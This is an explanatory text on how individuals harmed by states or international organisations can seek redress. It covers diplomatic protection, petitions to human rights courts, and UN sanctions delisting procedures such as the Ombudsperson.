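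Canada, as the company's national state, protested in a series of diplomatic notes from 1948 to 1952. It proposed arbitration, but Spain did not respond. Canada then tried to encourage a private settlement and stopped acting in 1955. Belgium sued at the ICJ in 1958, withdrew the case for negotiations and sued again in 1962.

In *Case Concerning the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970), the International Court of Justice rejected Belgium's claim on behalf of the company's Belgian shareholders by fifteen votes to one. Spain's measures had affected the company's rights, and under the company law of most countries only the company can sue over those. Shareholders may lose money as a result, but that loss alone does not give them a claim. They can complain only about an injury to their own rights, such as voting at meetings or receiving a declared dividend, and Belgium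 had not alleged one. The judges also feared that if every shareholder's government could intervene, many countries might bring competing claims over one large company.

Belgium argued that the shareholders would have no protection, since Canada had given up. The Court replied that Canada still had the right to claim, and that its failure to use that right, whatever the reasons, did not transfer it to Belgium. The company had lost everything it owned in Spain and, according to Belgium, could no longer pay for its own legal defence, but this did not give Belgium the right to claim because the company still existed in Canadian law. The investors therefore had no state to claim for them, and the Court never decided whether Spain had treated the company unlawfully.

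The 2006 articles keep this approach, with narrow exceptions. If a company is controlled by foreigners, does no substantial business where it is incorporated, and is both managed and financially controlled from one other country, that country counts as its national state. The shareholders' governments may claim if the company has ceased to exist for a reason unrelated to the injury. They may also claim if the state that harmed the company had required it to incorporate there to do business. Britain had argued for this rule in a dispute with Mexico over an oil company, pointing out that a government could otherwise insist on local incorporation and then use it to block every foreign protest. Guinea wanted a broader exception for Diallo's companies, but the ICJ found no basis for one in customary law. Many investors now avoid the problem by bringing arbitration against the host state themselves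 under investment treaties.

### When the victim's government will not act

Diplomatic protection is a claim by one state against another, so it cannot help people harmed by their own government. If a bank in their own country freezes their account because the UN has listed them, the state that carried out the measure is also the only one entitled to protect them. A government may also be reluctant to bring a claim when it voted for the measure or has troops in the coalition. The UN sanctions committee's 2002 delisting procedure had the same weakness, because a listed person had to persuade a government to raise the case.

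Some people have asked their national courts to make the government act. Feroz Abbasi, a British citizen whom American forces had captured in Afghanistan, was held at Guantánamo Bay without access to a court or a lawyer. In 2002 the English Court of Appeal said that he was in a "legal black hole" and called his detention objectionable, but it refused to order the foreign secretary to make any particular representations to Washington. British policy entitled Abbasi to have his request considered, and judges could step in if the government ignored the request or decided irrationally. Abbasi lost because the Foreign Office had considered his case and was already discussing the detainees with the Americans. He came home in January 2005, after negotiations between the two governments.

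South Africa's Constitutional Court went a little further in *Kaunda* (2004). Zimbabwe had arrested 69 South Africans on suspicion that they were heading to Equatorial Guinea to overthrow its government. They feared extradition there, an unfair trial and the death penalty. The judges found no constitutional right to diplomatic protection and dismissed the case, leaving the government to choose how and when to intervene. They added that clear evidence of a gross human rights abuse would make a request "difficult, and in extreme cases possibly impossible to refuse", and that a court could then order the government to respond.

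Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled similarly in 1980 in the case of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy, whom the four wartime Allies were holding in a Berlin prison. The court accepted that the government had a duty to protect Germans against foreign states but gave it wide discretion in how to do so.

The International Law Commission infers from cases like these that support is growing for a limited duty to consider protecting nationals who suffer serious abuse. That is a fair reading, but governments can easily satisfy a duty to consider. Abbasi, the 69 men and Hess all lost, and a foreign ministry that values good relations with the respondent can usually show that it considered the request.

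### Dual nationals, refugees and stateless people

If the victim has two nationalities, either government may claim against a third country, or both may claim together. One of these governments may claim against the other only if its own nationality was predominant, both at the time of the injury and when it presented the claim. The claimant government has to prove this from facts such as where the person lives, works, pays tax and has family.

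Older practice barred a government from bringing a claim for a dual national against that person's other country, and some governments still reject such claims. In 2019 Britain gave diplomatic protection to Nazanin Zaghari-Ratcliffe, a British-Iranian charity worker imprisoned in Tehran. Iran replied that it did not recognise dual nationality. She left Iran three years later, after Britain paid a decades-old debt of nearly 400 million pounds for tanks it had never delivered.

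In 1931 a claims commission between the United States and Mexico said that a state commits no international wrong by injuring a person without any nationality, so nobody could complain on that person's behalf. Article 8 of the 2006 articles abandons this view and lets a government claim for a stateless person who lives lawfully and habitually in its territory both when the injury happens and when it presents the claim. A government may claim on the same terms for refugees it has recognised, but not against their country of nationality, even though most refugees would want to complain about that country. The International Law Commission feared that allowing those claims would bring a flood of litigation and make governments less willing to accept refugees.

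The Commission presented Article 8 as a development of the law, and an English court held in 2006 that the article was "not yet part of international law". That case concerned British residents at Guantánamo who were not British nationals. A government that accepts the article may still refuse to take up a claim, as it may with its own citizens.

UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026), the UN refugee agency's annual statistical report, estimates that 4.5 million people were stateless at the end of 2025. About 1.8 million of them are Rohingya, of whom some 1.2 million live as refugees in Bangladesh. The true number of stateless people is probably much higher because many appear in no official register. Article 8 would not let Bangladesh claim for people whom Myanmar's army drove out, since they were living in Myanmar when the injury happened. The Gambia's suit avoided this obstacle because it did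 not depend on the victims' nationality or residence.

### Claims against an organisation

The International Law Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection cover only claims against states, but Article 45 of its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations extends the main conditions to claims against organisations. A government that claims for an injured person must satisfy the nationality rule, and where the local remedies rule applies, the victim must first have used any "available and effective remedy".

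An organisation usually has no territory and no ordinary courts, so the remedy a victim has to exhaust before the government takes up the claim might be an internal tribunal, an arbitration or a national court with jurisdiction. Many organisations offer outsiders none of these. A victim may then have nothing to exhaust, which removes one obstacle for the government. But the ICJ cannot hear cases against organisations, so the government can only negotiate unless the organisation agrees to arbitrate.

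Governments have sometimes won compensation for their nationals through negotiation. Belgians living in the Congo accused UN peacekeepers of killings, injuries and damage to property in the early 1960s, and Belgium took up their complaints. The UN examined about 1,400 claims and accepted 581. In 1965 it agreed to pay Belgium a lump sum of 1.5 million dollars, which Belgium was to distribute. Belgium had diplomatic weight and knew the country well, whereas Congolese victims would have needed their own government to press the force that was helping to keep it in power.

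### The Calvo objection

Latin American governments long faced claims brought through diplomatic protection. Foreign investors who lost money there could call on European powers or the United States, which sometimes sent warships. In 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports to make it pay debts and compensate their nationals. The Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo had argued decades earlier that foreigners should have the same rights as local people and take their disputes to the same courts. He saw diplomatic protection as a privilege for rich countries' citizens and a pretext for their governments to intervene.

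Governments in the region turned the idea into the Calvo Clause, a contract term in which a foreign company promised not to seek its government's help. Investors' home states replied that the promise had no effect, because under the *Mavrommatis* reasoning the claim belonged to the state and the company could not waive it. That answer depends on the fiction that an injury to a national is an injury to the state. If the right belongs to the injured person, as the International Law Commission is inclined to think, it is harder to explain why that person cannot waive it. In 1926 a United States-Mexico claims commission took a middle position in a case about an American dredging company. It held that the company had to keep its promise to take contract disputes to Mexican courts, but could not sign away its government's right to protest against a breach of international law.

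The UN Charter's ban on force has since dealt with the gravest part of Calvo's complaint, and the 2006 articles allow only peaceful means. A powerful government still has an advantage because it can tie trade or aid to its citizen's claim, while a poor one may be unable to afford the lawyers. Neither has much leverage over an enforcer it depends on for its own security.

The Commission defends diplomatic protection on the ground that individuals now have many rights under international law but few remedies. Where the respondent has not agreed to accept complaints directly from people or companies, the victim's government may be the only party able to bring a claim.

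## Individual petition to human rights courts

In an individual petition, a person, group or company files a complaint directly with an international body. Youssef Nada, for example, could complain about Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg without a government taking up his case, because Switzerland is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. For decades, only states and a screening commission could bring a case before the court. *The role of civil society in investment treaty arbitration* (El Hosseny, 2016) describes how victims slowly gained a place in the proceedings, first by sitting with the commission and then by filing written statements. Since 1998 they have been able to go straight to the court, and no party to the Convention can opt out.

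### From application to judgment

Nada applied on 19 February 2008, three months after the Swiss Federal Court had dismissed his appeal. Under Article 34 of the Convention, individuals, groups and private organisations may apply if they claim that a state party has violated their own rights. Companies qualify, but public authorities such as town councils do not. The applicant's nationality does not matter, so Nada could apply even though he was an Italian and Egyptian citizen living outside Switzerland.

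*Victim status* requires that the act complained of affected the applicant personally. An applicant can lose it if the state admits the violation and makes amends. Switzerland argued that Nada was no longer a victim because it had lifted the travel ban in September 2009. The judges disagreed, since Switzerland had merely followed the UN's delisting and had neither admitted a wrong nor compensated him. They had earlier reached a similar conclusion about Ekin, a Basque cultural association whose book France had banned. El Hosseny writes that Ekin remained a victim because redress had taken nine years.

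Under Article 35, applicants must also exhaust local remedies and then apply within four months of the final national decision (six months in Nada's time). The court rejects anonymous applications and complaints that another international body has already taken up. It can also reject a case in which the applicant suffered no significant disadvantage, or one that is "manifestly ill-founded", meaning that it shows no sign of a violation. Nada lost part of his case on this last ground because the Strasbourg judges held that a ban on entering Switzerland did not amount to detention, although the Swiss Federal Court had compared his situation to house arrest.

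A single judge can reject a plainly inadmissible application. Committees of three judges decide cases that raise familiar issues, and chambers of seven decide most of the others. A chamber can pass a case that raises a serious question of interpretation to the Grand Chamber of seventeen judges, as one did with Nada's case in 2010. In September 2012, four and a half years after he applied, the Grand Chamber found that Switzerland had violated his right to respect for private and family life and his right to an effective remedy. It ordered Switzerland to pay 30,000 euros towards his legal costs.

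The court can award compensation, but it cannot strike down a national law or remove anyone from a UN list. After a judgment, the Committee of Ministers, on which all the member governments sit, checks that the state has paid and has dealt with the cause of the violation. If a government refuses, the Committee can ask the court to rule that it has disobeyed. The court made such a ruling against Turkey in July 2022 for failing to free the activist Osman Kavala, but Turkey still did not release him.

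Few applicants get as far as Nada did. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026), the court assigned 31,800 new applications to judges in 2025, or 0.43 for every 10,000 inhabitants of the member states. The rate excludes Russia, which ceased to be a party in 2022. The court decided 38,573 applications that year, declaring 74.1 per cent inadmissible and giving judgment on 18.2 per cent. Most of the rest ended in a settlement or were struck out for other reasons. The registry closed another 8,300 files before they reached a judge, nearly all because the form was incomplete. These figures do not measure how many of the rejected complaints had merit, because a late or incomplete application fails whatever its substance.

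The European Court of Human Rights' backlog fell to 53,450 applications at the end of 2025, the lowest level in about twenty years. More than a third of them were against Turkey. The court's *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026* (2026) shows that the backlog had grown to 59,800 by the end of October 2026. In the first ten months of 2026 the court received 33,550 applications, 22 per cent more than in the same period of 2025. It gives priority to urgent cases and to some that raise important legal questions, which it calls "impact" cases. ECHR Blog (2026) reports that the average time to deal with an impact case has fallen from 68 months to 28.

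Someone facing immediate and irreversible harm can ask the court to order the state to postpone an action that would cause it, such as a deportation. The court granted 222 such requests in 2025 and dismissed 495. It turned away many more because they fell outside the rule on interim measures.

### Complaints in the public interest

The Convention does not permit an *actio popularis*, a complaint that someone brings for the public good without being personally affected. When Belgium deported the Conkas, a Roma family, to Slovakia, a Belgian human rights league joined their application as an "indirect victim". The court heard the family's case but rejected the league's, because the league had not suffered the alleged ill-treatment or detention.

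The court made an exception in 2014 for Valentin Câmpeanu, a young Romanian with severe learning disabilities who had died in a psychiatric hospital. He had no relatives or guardian, so the judges let an organisation complain for him without his authorisation. They reasoned that the state might otherwise "escape accountability" (quoted in El Hosseny).

Climate change raised a different problem because it affects everyone to some degree. Four elderly Swiss women and an association called Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz complained that Switzerland was doing too little to cut emissions. Heatwaves are especially dangerous for older people. The association had more than 2,500 members, all women aged 64 or over, according to Greenpeace's *Victory for Swiss senior women for climate protection*.

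In April 2024 the Grand Chamber rejected the four women's complaints and accepted the association's. It set a deliberately strict test for individuals, who had to show a high intensity of exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection. The women were at greater risk than most people but did not meet this test.

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights applied a different test to the association than to the individual applicants. An association must be lawfully established in the country concerned or entitled to act there, and must be dedicated to defending the human rights of its members or other affected people. It must also be genuinely qualified and representative enough to act for people in that country who face specific threats from climate change. It does not have to prove that any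 of them would individually qualify as a victim. The judges reasoned that climate cases are too complex and costly for most individuals, and that associations can also speak for people who will be harmed later.

The court found that Switzerland had failed to protect the private and family life of the association's members against climate change, and that the Swiss courts had wrongly refused to hear the association. A legal analysis, *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law*, welcomes the opening for associations but objects that the judgment effectively shuts individuals out. This objection is strong because a person whom no association chooses to represent has little chance. The judges justified the new rule by the special features of climate change, so an association with a complaint about something else cannot count on it.

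Switzerland was slow to accept the result. In June 2024 both houses of its parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. The Committee of Ministers kept the case open in March 2025 and asked for more information about how the government had set its emissions targets.

### The Americas, Africa and the UN committees

In the Americas, a complaint goes first to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Any person or group may petition it, as may any non-governmental organisation legally recognised in a member state of the Organization of American States. The petitioner need not be the victim. Only the Commission or a state can then take the case to the Inter-American Court, and only against a state that has accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States has not, but the Commission can still examine petitions against it. In 2020 the Commission found that the United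 States had violated the rights of Djamel Ameziane, an Algerian held for more than eleven years at Guantánamo Bay, but it could only recommend that he receive redress.

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights can hear complaints directly from individuals only if the respondent state has made a separate declaration allowing it. Amnesty International's *20 Years of the African Court* (2026) reports that 34 of the African Union's 55 members have joined the court. Twelve have made the declaration, but only seven were in force in July 2026: those of Burkina Faso, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, Malawi, Mali and Niger. Rwanda withdrew its declaration in 2016, Tanzania in 2019, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire in 2020, and Tunisia in 2025. Tunisia's withdrawal took effect in March 2026, but cases filed before then continue, according to a statement by civil society groups on allAfrica.

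Amnesty International says that all five countries withdrew in response to specific judgments they disagreed with. The first four cited their sovereignty, but *International courts and sovereignty politics*, a comparative study of those withdrawals, finds a variety of political agendas behind that argument. The court had decided more than twice as many cases on the merits against Tanzania as against all other countries together, so Tanzania's withdrawal removed its main source of cases. Of 363 complaints in twenty years, the court has decided 147 on the merits and found a violation in 105.

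*The folly of asking states to voluntarily submit to a higher power* (Tardzenyuy, 2026) criticises the reliance on optional declarations. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights accepts complaints from individuals and organisations, whether or not they are victims, and can refer a case to the court even if the state has made no declaration. *An Underutilised Lifeline* (Bello, 2026) recommends such referrals, but the Commission has made only three, the last in 2013. In 2025 the Commission and the court adopted joint guidelines on transferring cases, which may make referrals more common.

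The UN's human rights committees hear individual complaints against states that have accepted their procedure. They respond with "views", which governments do not generally regard as binding. Even so, one committee helped Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, a Belgian couple whom the Security Council had put on its al-Qaeda list at Belgium's request. In 2008 the Human Rights Committee found that Belgium had violated their rights by proposing their names before a criminal investigation had finished. The Committee could not instruct the Security Council to remove them, but it told Belgium to do all it could to have them removed, and the Security Council's committee delisted them in July 2009.

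### When the act belongs to an organisation

In practice, all these bodies can hear complaints only against states. A claimant harmed by the UN, NATO or the African Union must find a member state whose own conduct the court can examine.

In the Kosovo cases of 2007, *Behrami and Saramati*, the Strasbourg court decided that the conduct complained of was not that of the states being sued. The Behrami family had complained about unexploded cluster bombs. The judges held that supervising mine clearance was the task of the UN's civil administration in Kosovo, not of the French troops. Ruzhdi Saramati complained that KFOR, the international military force, had held him for about six months on the orders of its commanders, first a Norwegian officer and then a French one. NATO was directing the force, but the judges held that the Security Council had "ultimate authority and control". The force was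 exercising powers "lawfully delegated" by the Council, as quoted in the case summary *Behrami and Behrami v France; Saramati v France Germany and Norway*.

The International Law Commission's test of effective control attributes conduct to whoever actually directed it, and would more readily have made NATO or the officers' own governments responsible. The judges were also reluctant to interfere with UN peacekeeping. Later in 2007 the European Court of Human Rights applied the same reasoning to the claim of a landowner in Kosovo who said that Greek soldiers had occupied his land since 1999 without paying him. This was an ordinary property dispute involving identifiable soldiers, and deciding it would hardly have endangered a peace mission. In its 2011 *Al-Jedda* judgment on Iraq, the court limited the damage by holding the United Kingdom responsible for its troops, but it distinguished the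 Kosovo cases and did not overrule them.

The court also rejects complaints when an organisation has acted entirely through its own staff. The European Commission dismissed Bernard Connolly, one of its officials, after he published a book against monetary union, and he complained against all fifteen states then in the EU. In 2008 the court declared his application inadmissible because none of them had taken part in the decision to dismiss him. The court accepted in *Waite and Kennedy* (1999), a case about an organisation's immunity from employment claims, that states still have some responsibility for the organisations they create.

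Femi Falana, a Nigerian human rights lawyer, sued the African Union in the African Court after Nigeria refused to make the declaration that would let its people bring cases there. He sued the Union as the representative of its member states, arguing that the declaration requirement violated the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. In *Falana v. African Union* (2012), the majority held that the court had no jurisdiction because the African Union had its own legal personality, was not a party to the court's founding protocol, and could not stand in for its members. Three judges dissented. Falana therefore could not challenge the requirement before the court, since he could sue neither Nigeria nor the African Union there.

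### States that carry out an organisation's decisions

Claimants have done better when a state's own officials have carried out an organisation's decision on that state's territory. In May 1993 Ireland impounded an aircraft at Dublin that Bosphorus Airways, a Turkish company, had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline. An EU regulation implementing UN sanctions against Yugoslavia required Ireland to do so. Bosphorus had no part in the war and lost most of its four-year lease.

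In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), the Strasbourg court held that a state remains responsible for what its officials do even when an international organisation has ordered it. But because the court also wanted states to be able to cooperate in such organisations, it presumes that a state has respected the Convention if the state had no choice about the measure and the organisation protects human rights to a comparable standard. An applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection was "manifestly deficient" in their case. The EU met the standard because it had courts that could review its measures, and the applicant, Bosphorus, lost.

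Six of the seventeen judges agreed with the result but worried that the test would give people less protection when a complaint involved EU law. Their concern was reasonable, because the court did not find the presumption rebutted until 2021, in a case where France had surrendered a man to Romania under a European arrest warrant despite solid evidence of overcrowding in the prison where he would be held.

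Nada's case concerned the UN, which had no court to review its sanctions. France intervened to argue that, as in the Kosovo cases, the Security Council was responsible for the act, in this case his travel ban, and Switzerland was not. The judges rejected this because Swiss authorities had imposed the ban and refused his requests for exemptions. They accepted that the resolutions were strict, but found that Switzerland had some freedom in applying them. It could have taken account of his age, his health and the enclave's unusual position. It had also waited until September 2009 to tell the sanctions committee that the Swiss prosecutor had cleared him in 2005. By focusing on these failings, the judges avoided deciding whether the Convention or a Council resolution prevails when a state cannot obey both.

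Khalaf Al-Dulimi's case made that question harder to avoid. The Security Council had ordered states to freeze the assets of senior figures in Saddam Hussein's government and transfer them to a development fund for Iraq. Its sanctions committee believed Al-Dulimi had managed money for the Iraqi secret services, and it listed both him and Montana Management, a Panamanian company he ran. Switzerland moved to confiscate their assets. The Swiss Federal Court checked that the names were on the list but refused to examine whether they belonged there.

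In *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found by fifteen votes to two that the Swiss courts' refusal to review a UN sanctions listing had violated the right to a fair hearing. The Security Council resolution did not expressly forbid courts to review a listing, so the judges read it as permitting enough scrutiny to prevent arbitrary treatment. Al-Dulimi and his company should have had a genuine opportunity to show a Swiss court that their listing was arbitrary. The EU's highest court had already required judicial review of UN listings under EU law in its *Kadi* judgments.

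Judge Angelika Nussberger dissented. She thought that the Council's instructions were clear and that the majority had read into them a permission they did not contain. Under the majority's approach, if a Swiss court finds a listing arbitrary and the sanctions committee keeps the name, Switzerland will have to disobey either its own court or the Council. A hearing at home still helps the person on the list, because a state that might lose in court has a reason to press for delisting.

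### The European Union's accession

If the EU joined the European Convention on Human Rights, it would become the first organisation that people could sue in Strasbourg. The Treaty of Lisbon has obliged it to join since December 2009. Negotiators agreed on a draft accession agreement in 2013, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2014, in Opinion 2/13, that the draft was incompatible with the EU treaties. Negotiators produced a revised draft in March 2023. The European Commission asked the Court of Justice to assess it on 21 November 2025, and the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

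The main unresolved issue is the EU's common foreign and security policy, which includes its military and police missions abroad. The Court of Justice has only limited power over such acts, and in 2014 it refused to let Strasbourg review acts it could not review itself. Butler (2026), in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession*, argues that the court should reject the new draft too, because the treaties have not changed on this point. *Between lights and shadows*, a commentary on the Commission's request, suggests that the court may have received an incomplete draft, because the negotiators left this issue for the EU to settle internally. Excluding foreign policy would satisfy Butler's objection, but it would keep some of the EU's most coercive acts out of Strasbourg.

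Under the 2023 draft, an applicant could sue the EU, a member state or both. The EU could join a case brought only against a state, as a "co-respondent", if the state could have avoided the violation only by disobeying EU law. The Strasbourg court would then hold both responsible, so the applicant would not have to work out which was to blame. However, the EU would decide whether the conditions for joining were met, and the Strasbourg court would have to accept its assessment. *EU Accession to the ECHR*, a study of how the agreement would work inside the EU, warns that a restrictive approach would leave the present gap in accountability in place. The EU institutions have not yet agreed on their internal rules for these decisions. Even if the Court of Justice approves the draft, the EU and all 46 members of the Council of Europe must ratify the agreement.

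### People outside the state's territory

A complaint against a state party can also fail because the applicant was outside the state's jurisdiction, which is normally limited to its own territory. In April 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade and killed sixteen people. Relatives and a survivor complained against the seventeen European NATO members that were parties to the Convention. The Strasbourg court rejected the case in *Banković* (2001) because bombing people did not bring them within a state's jurisdiction. It has since recognised exceptions, mainly where a state controls foreign territory or its agents have physical control over a person.

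These exceptions have produced different results for people crossing the Mediterranean. In 2009 Italian crews took about 200 people aboard their ships at sea and handed them over in Libya. The court found in *Hirsi Jamaa v. Italy* (2012) that Italy had jurisdiction over them while they were on its ships and had violated their rights. Italy later gave Libya boats, training and money so that the Libyan coast guard could intercept migrants itself.

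*S.S. and Others v. Italy* (2025) arose from this arrangement. In November 2017 a rubber boat carrying about 150 people got into difficulty off Libya, and the rescue centre in Rome alerted nearby ships. A Libyan patrol boat that Italy had donated and a charity's rescue ship reached the scene. At least twenty people died, and the Libyan crew took some of the survivors back to Libya. Survivors and relatives of the dead complained against Italy.

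The court declared the application inadmissible. It recognised that such agreements expose very vulnerable people to serious risk, but found that Italy's funding, equipment and help with coordination did not give it control over the waters or the Libyan crew. *Time to ring the Bell* (Carlier and Frasca, 2026) calls the resulting obstacle practically insurmountable for victims and contrasts the decision with recent EU judgments that make it easier to hold Frontex, the EU's border agency, liable.

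The court has been similarly cautious about climate change. The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases* describes how the court refused to let applicants in Portugal sue 32 other countries over emissions that affected them at home. Jurisdiction based on harmful effects alone could make every state answerable to people almost anywhere, which few governments accepted when they signed the Convention.

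Carlier and Frasca make a narrower proposal for migration cases. If applicants produce initial evidence of a real link to a state, such as an agreement and substantial funding, the court would presume the state was involved and require it to produce documents showing otherwise. That would help survivors who cannot obtain records of who gave the orders at sea. It would not help if the documents showed that the Libyan crew acted on its own, unless the court also accepted that paying for and equipping the crew could create jurisdiction.

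## United Nations sanctions, from asking one's government to petitioning in person

Only the Security Council or the committee in charge of a UN sanctions list can remove a name, such as Youssef Nada's, from it. Each set of UN sanctions has its own committee, made up of all fifteen Council members. A committee normally decides by consensus, so a single member can keep a name on the list by objecting to its removal.

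When the Security Council began listing individuals, the people it listed had no way to ask for removal. The Council has since changed the procedure several times, and someone listed for links to al-Qaeda or Islamic State can now take the case to an independent official, the Ombudsperson. The sanctions committee has never overturned the Ombudsperson's recommendations. People on the UN's other lists have no such official.

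### From no procedure to the Focal Point

UN sanctions in the 1990s mostly restricted trade with whole countries. The embargo on Iraq caused so much civilian suffering that governments looked for ways to target leaders instead. Biersteker and van den Herik (2026), in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, date the first listing of an individual to April 2000, when a committee named the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar. A senior UN official told them that at first "no one thought about individual rights to due process", because officials expected the targets to be politicians and other public figures. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the committee added many private businesspeople and charities. The committee did not have to notify them or give reasons, and they had nobody to petition.

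In 2002 the committee allowed listed people to approach the government of the country where they lived or held citizenship. That government could raise the case with the government that had proposed the listing, and if both agreed, they could ask the committee to review it. The listed person took no part in these talks and had no right to know what the governments had said.

A willing government could help its citizens get off the list. In November 2001 the committee listed three Swedish citizens of Somali origin because of their links to a money transfer network. Sweden took up their cases with the United States, and the committee removed two of them in August 2002, shortly before it adopted the formal procedure. The third stayed on the list until 2006. People whose own government was indifferent, or had proposed the listing, had no other way to seek removal.

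In December 2006, the Security Council adopted resolution 1730, which set up the Focal Point, an office in the UN Secretariat that accepted petitions directly from people and organisations on any UN sanctions list. The Focal Point forwarded each petition to the governments concerned and the relevant committee, and later told the petitioner the outcome. It did not assess the merits, and checked only whether a repeated petition contained anything new. When Nada used it in 2007, he learned that a state had objected to his removal but not which one.

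A committee still acted on a petition only if one of its members or another government concerned specifically recommended removal from the sanctions list, according to *Sanctions*, a briefing by the research organisation Security Council Report. Aisha Gaddafi, daughter of Libya's former leader, had the Libyan government's support when she petitioned. In October 2023 the committee lifted her travel ban but kept her assets frozen.

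### The Kadi case

The UN added Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its al-Qaeda sanctions list in October 2001. Within days, the European Union added him to the regulation it used to carry out the UN's asset freezes. Kadi could not sue the Security Council, but he could ask the EU's courts to annul the regulation.

The Court of First Instance, then the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed his case in September 2005. It reasoned that EU members' duty to obey the Security Council overrode their duties under any other treaty, so reviewing the regulation would mean reviewing the Council's decision. The judges thought they could review that decision only for breaches of peremptory norms, such as the ban on torture, and they found none.

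In September 2008 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that decision. It held that the regulation, like all EU law, had to respect fundamental rights, though it claimed no power over the Security Council itself. The EU had never told Kadi what the evidence against him was, so he could not answer it and no court could check it. The judges also considered whether the UN's own procedure gave him enough protection, and found that even with the Focal Point it was still "in essence diplomatic and intergovernmental". They annulled the regulation as far as it concerned him, but left it in force for three months so that the EU could correct the faults.

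The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the UN committee's reasons, invited his comments and listed him again before the three months ran out. He sued again and won in the lower court in 2010. The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled against them. The court held that the EU needed evidence for at least one of its stated reasons and had produced none that justified the listing.

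The committee had already removed Kadi from the UN list in October 2012, eleven years after listing him, on the Ombudsperson's recommendation. In March 2012, a federal court in Washington had rejected his challenge to a separate American freeze.

The 2008 ruling threatened how the sanctions worked, because the Security Council relies on governments to freeze accounts. If the EU regulation lost force, the member states would have to release the money in breach of the UN Charter or defy their own highest court. Biersteker and van den Herik describe a fear at the time that other countries would follow Europe's example and stop treating UN sanctions as compulsory.

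Judges outside the EU were also criticising the UN procedure. Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen on the al-Qaeda list, had lived in Canada's embassy in Sudan for more than a year because his government would not bring him home. In June 2009 a Canadian federal judge ordered his return and called the procedure "a denial of basic legal remedies". The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson that December, fifteen months after Kadi's victory. That victory probably had more effect than a ruling against a single small country would have had, because the EU's regulation covered 27 countries and some of the world's largest banks.

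### The Ombudsperson

Any person, company or organisation on the al-Qaeda list may petition the Ombudsperson without a government's help. The list has also covered Islamic State since 2015. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, became the first Ombudsperson in 2010. The Ombudsperson asks governments for information, puts their points to the petitioner, and usually interviews the petitioner in person. The Ombudsperson then reports to the committee on whether there is still a reasonable and credible basis for the listing.

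At first the committee's usual rule applied, so one government could still keep a name on the list. In 2011 the Council reversed this rule for delisting, so a recommendation to remove a name now takes effect unless all fifteen members of the committee agree to reject it. A member that cannot get that agreement may refer the case to the Council, where keeping the name would require an ordinary vote. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name, it stays.

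Yassine Chekkouri's case shows how long this takes. The Ombudsperson sent his petition to the committee in June 2023, spent six months gathering information and four in dialogue, and submitted the report in April 2024. The committee discussed it in June and removed him from the sanctions list on 23 August. He received the formal notice two weeks later, more than fourteen months after the process began.

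Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who was then Ombudsperson, reported in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) that the office had accepted 111 petitions from its opening to 26 September 2024. Of the 102 that had gone through the whole process, the committee granted 71 (about 70 per cent) and refused 31. Petitioners had a lawyer in 64 of the 111 cases.

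The successful petitions removed 66 individuals and 28 companies and other organisations. Organisations had filed only six petitions on their own and two jointly with an individual, but one petition can cover several organisations. Biersteker and van den Herik think the procedure suits individuals better, because it does not make clear who may act for an organisation. A company whose directors have resigned, or a charity whose members disagree about who leads it, could struggle to show that its petition is authorised.

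Until 2024, petitioners received only a summary of the information in their case. Since June of that year, the rules have entitled them to a redacted copy of the Ombudsperson's report, whether they win or lose. The public learns the names of those who succeed but cannot read the reports. Malanjum suggested publishing edited versions in successful cases, but acknowledged that governments might then share less information.

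The Ombudsperson considers only the information available now and does not examine whether the original listing was justified. Even a successful petitioner therefore gets no finding that the committee made a mistake, and no compensation. Banks may also continue to treat a person as a risk after the listing ends.

The Ombudsperson also depends on governments for information, and they do not always provide it. In the two cases completed between March and September 2024, seven states did not answer the office's requests. The office had 22 agreements or arrangements for seeing classified material, but governments could still decide what to show it. Malanjum complained that the UN Secretariat retained some control over the office's administration, that there was no deputy to protect the staff's independence if the post fell vacant, and that the UN's shortage of cash was disrupting travel for interviews.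 He added that governments should not "attempt to influence or coax" the Ombudsperson towards an outcome.

No new petitions arrived during those six months. Malanjum suspected that many people on the list did not know about the procedure, and had started giving talks and recruiting volunteer lawyers, particularly in South-East Asia. The people who do petition may be those with the best cases or the best advice, so a 70 per cent success rate does not mean that 70 per cent of the list should come off.

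### Whether access reduced litigation

Biersteker and van den Herik argue that the Ombudsperson has drawn disputes away from the courts. They found 50 challenges to UN listings that ended between 2000 and 2023. Of the 19 that ended before the Ombudsperson began work in 2010, 18 concerned the al-Qaeda list, compared with 14 of the 31 that ended later. The last challenge to an al-Qaeda listing ended in June 2017, and all 13 that ended from 2018 to 2023 concerned lists that the Ombudsperson does not cover.

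The size of the lists does not fully explain the difference. In August 2025 the other lists contained 536 of the UN's 879 listings, or 61 per cent. If people on every list had been equally likely to sue, about five of the last 13 challenges would have concerned al-Qaeda listings.

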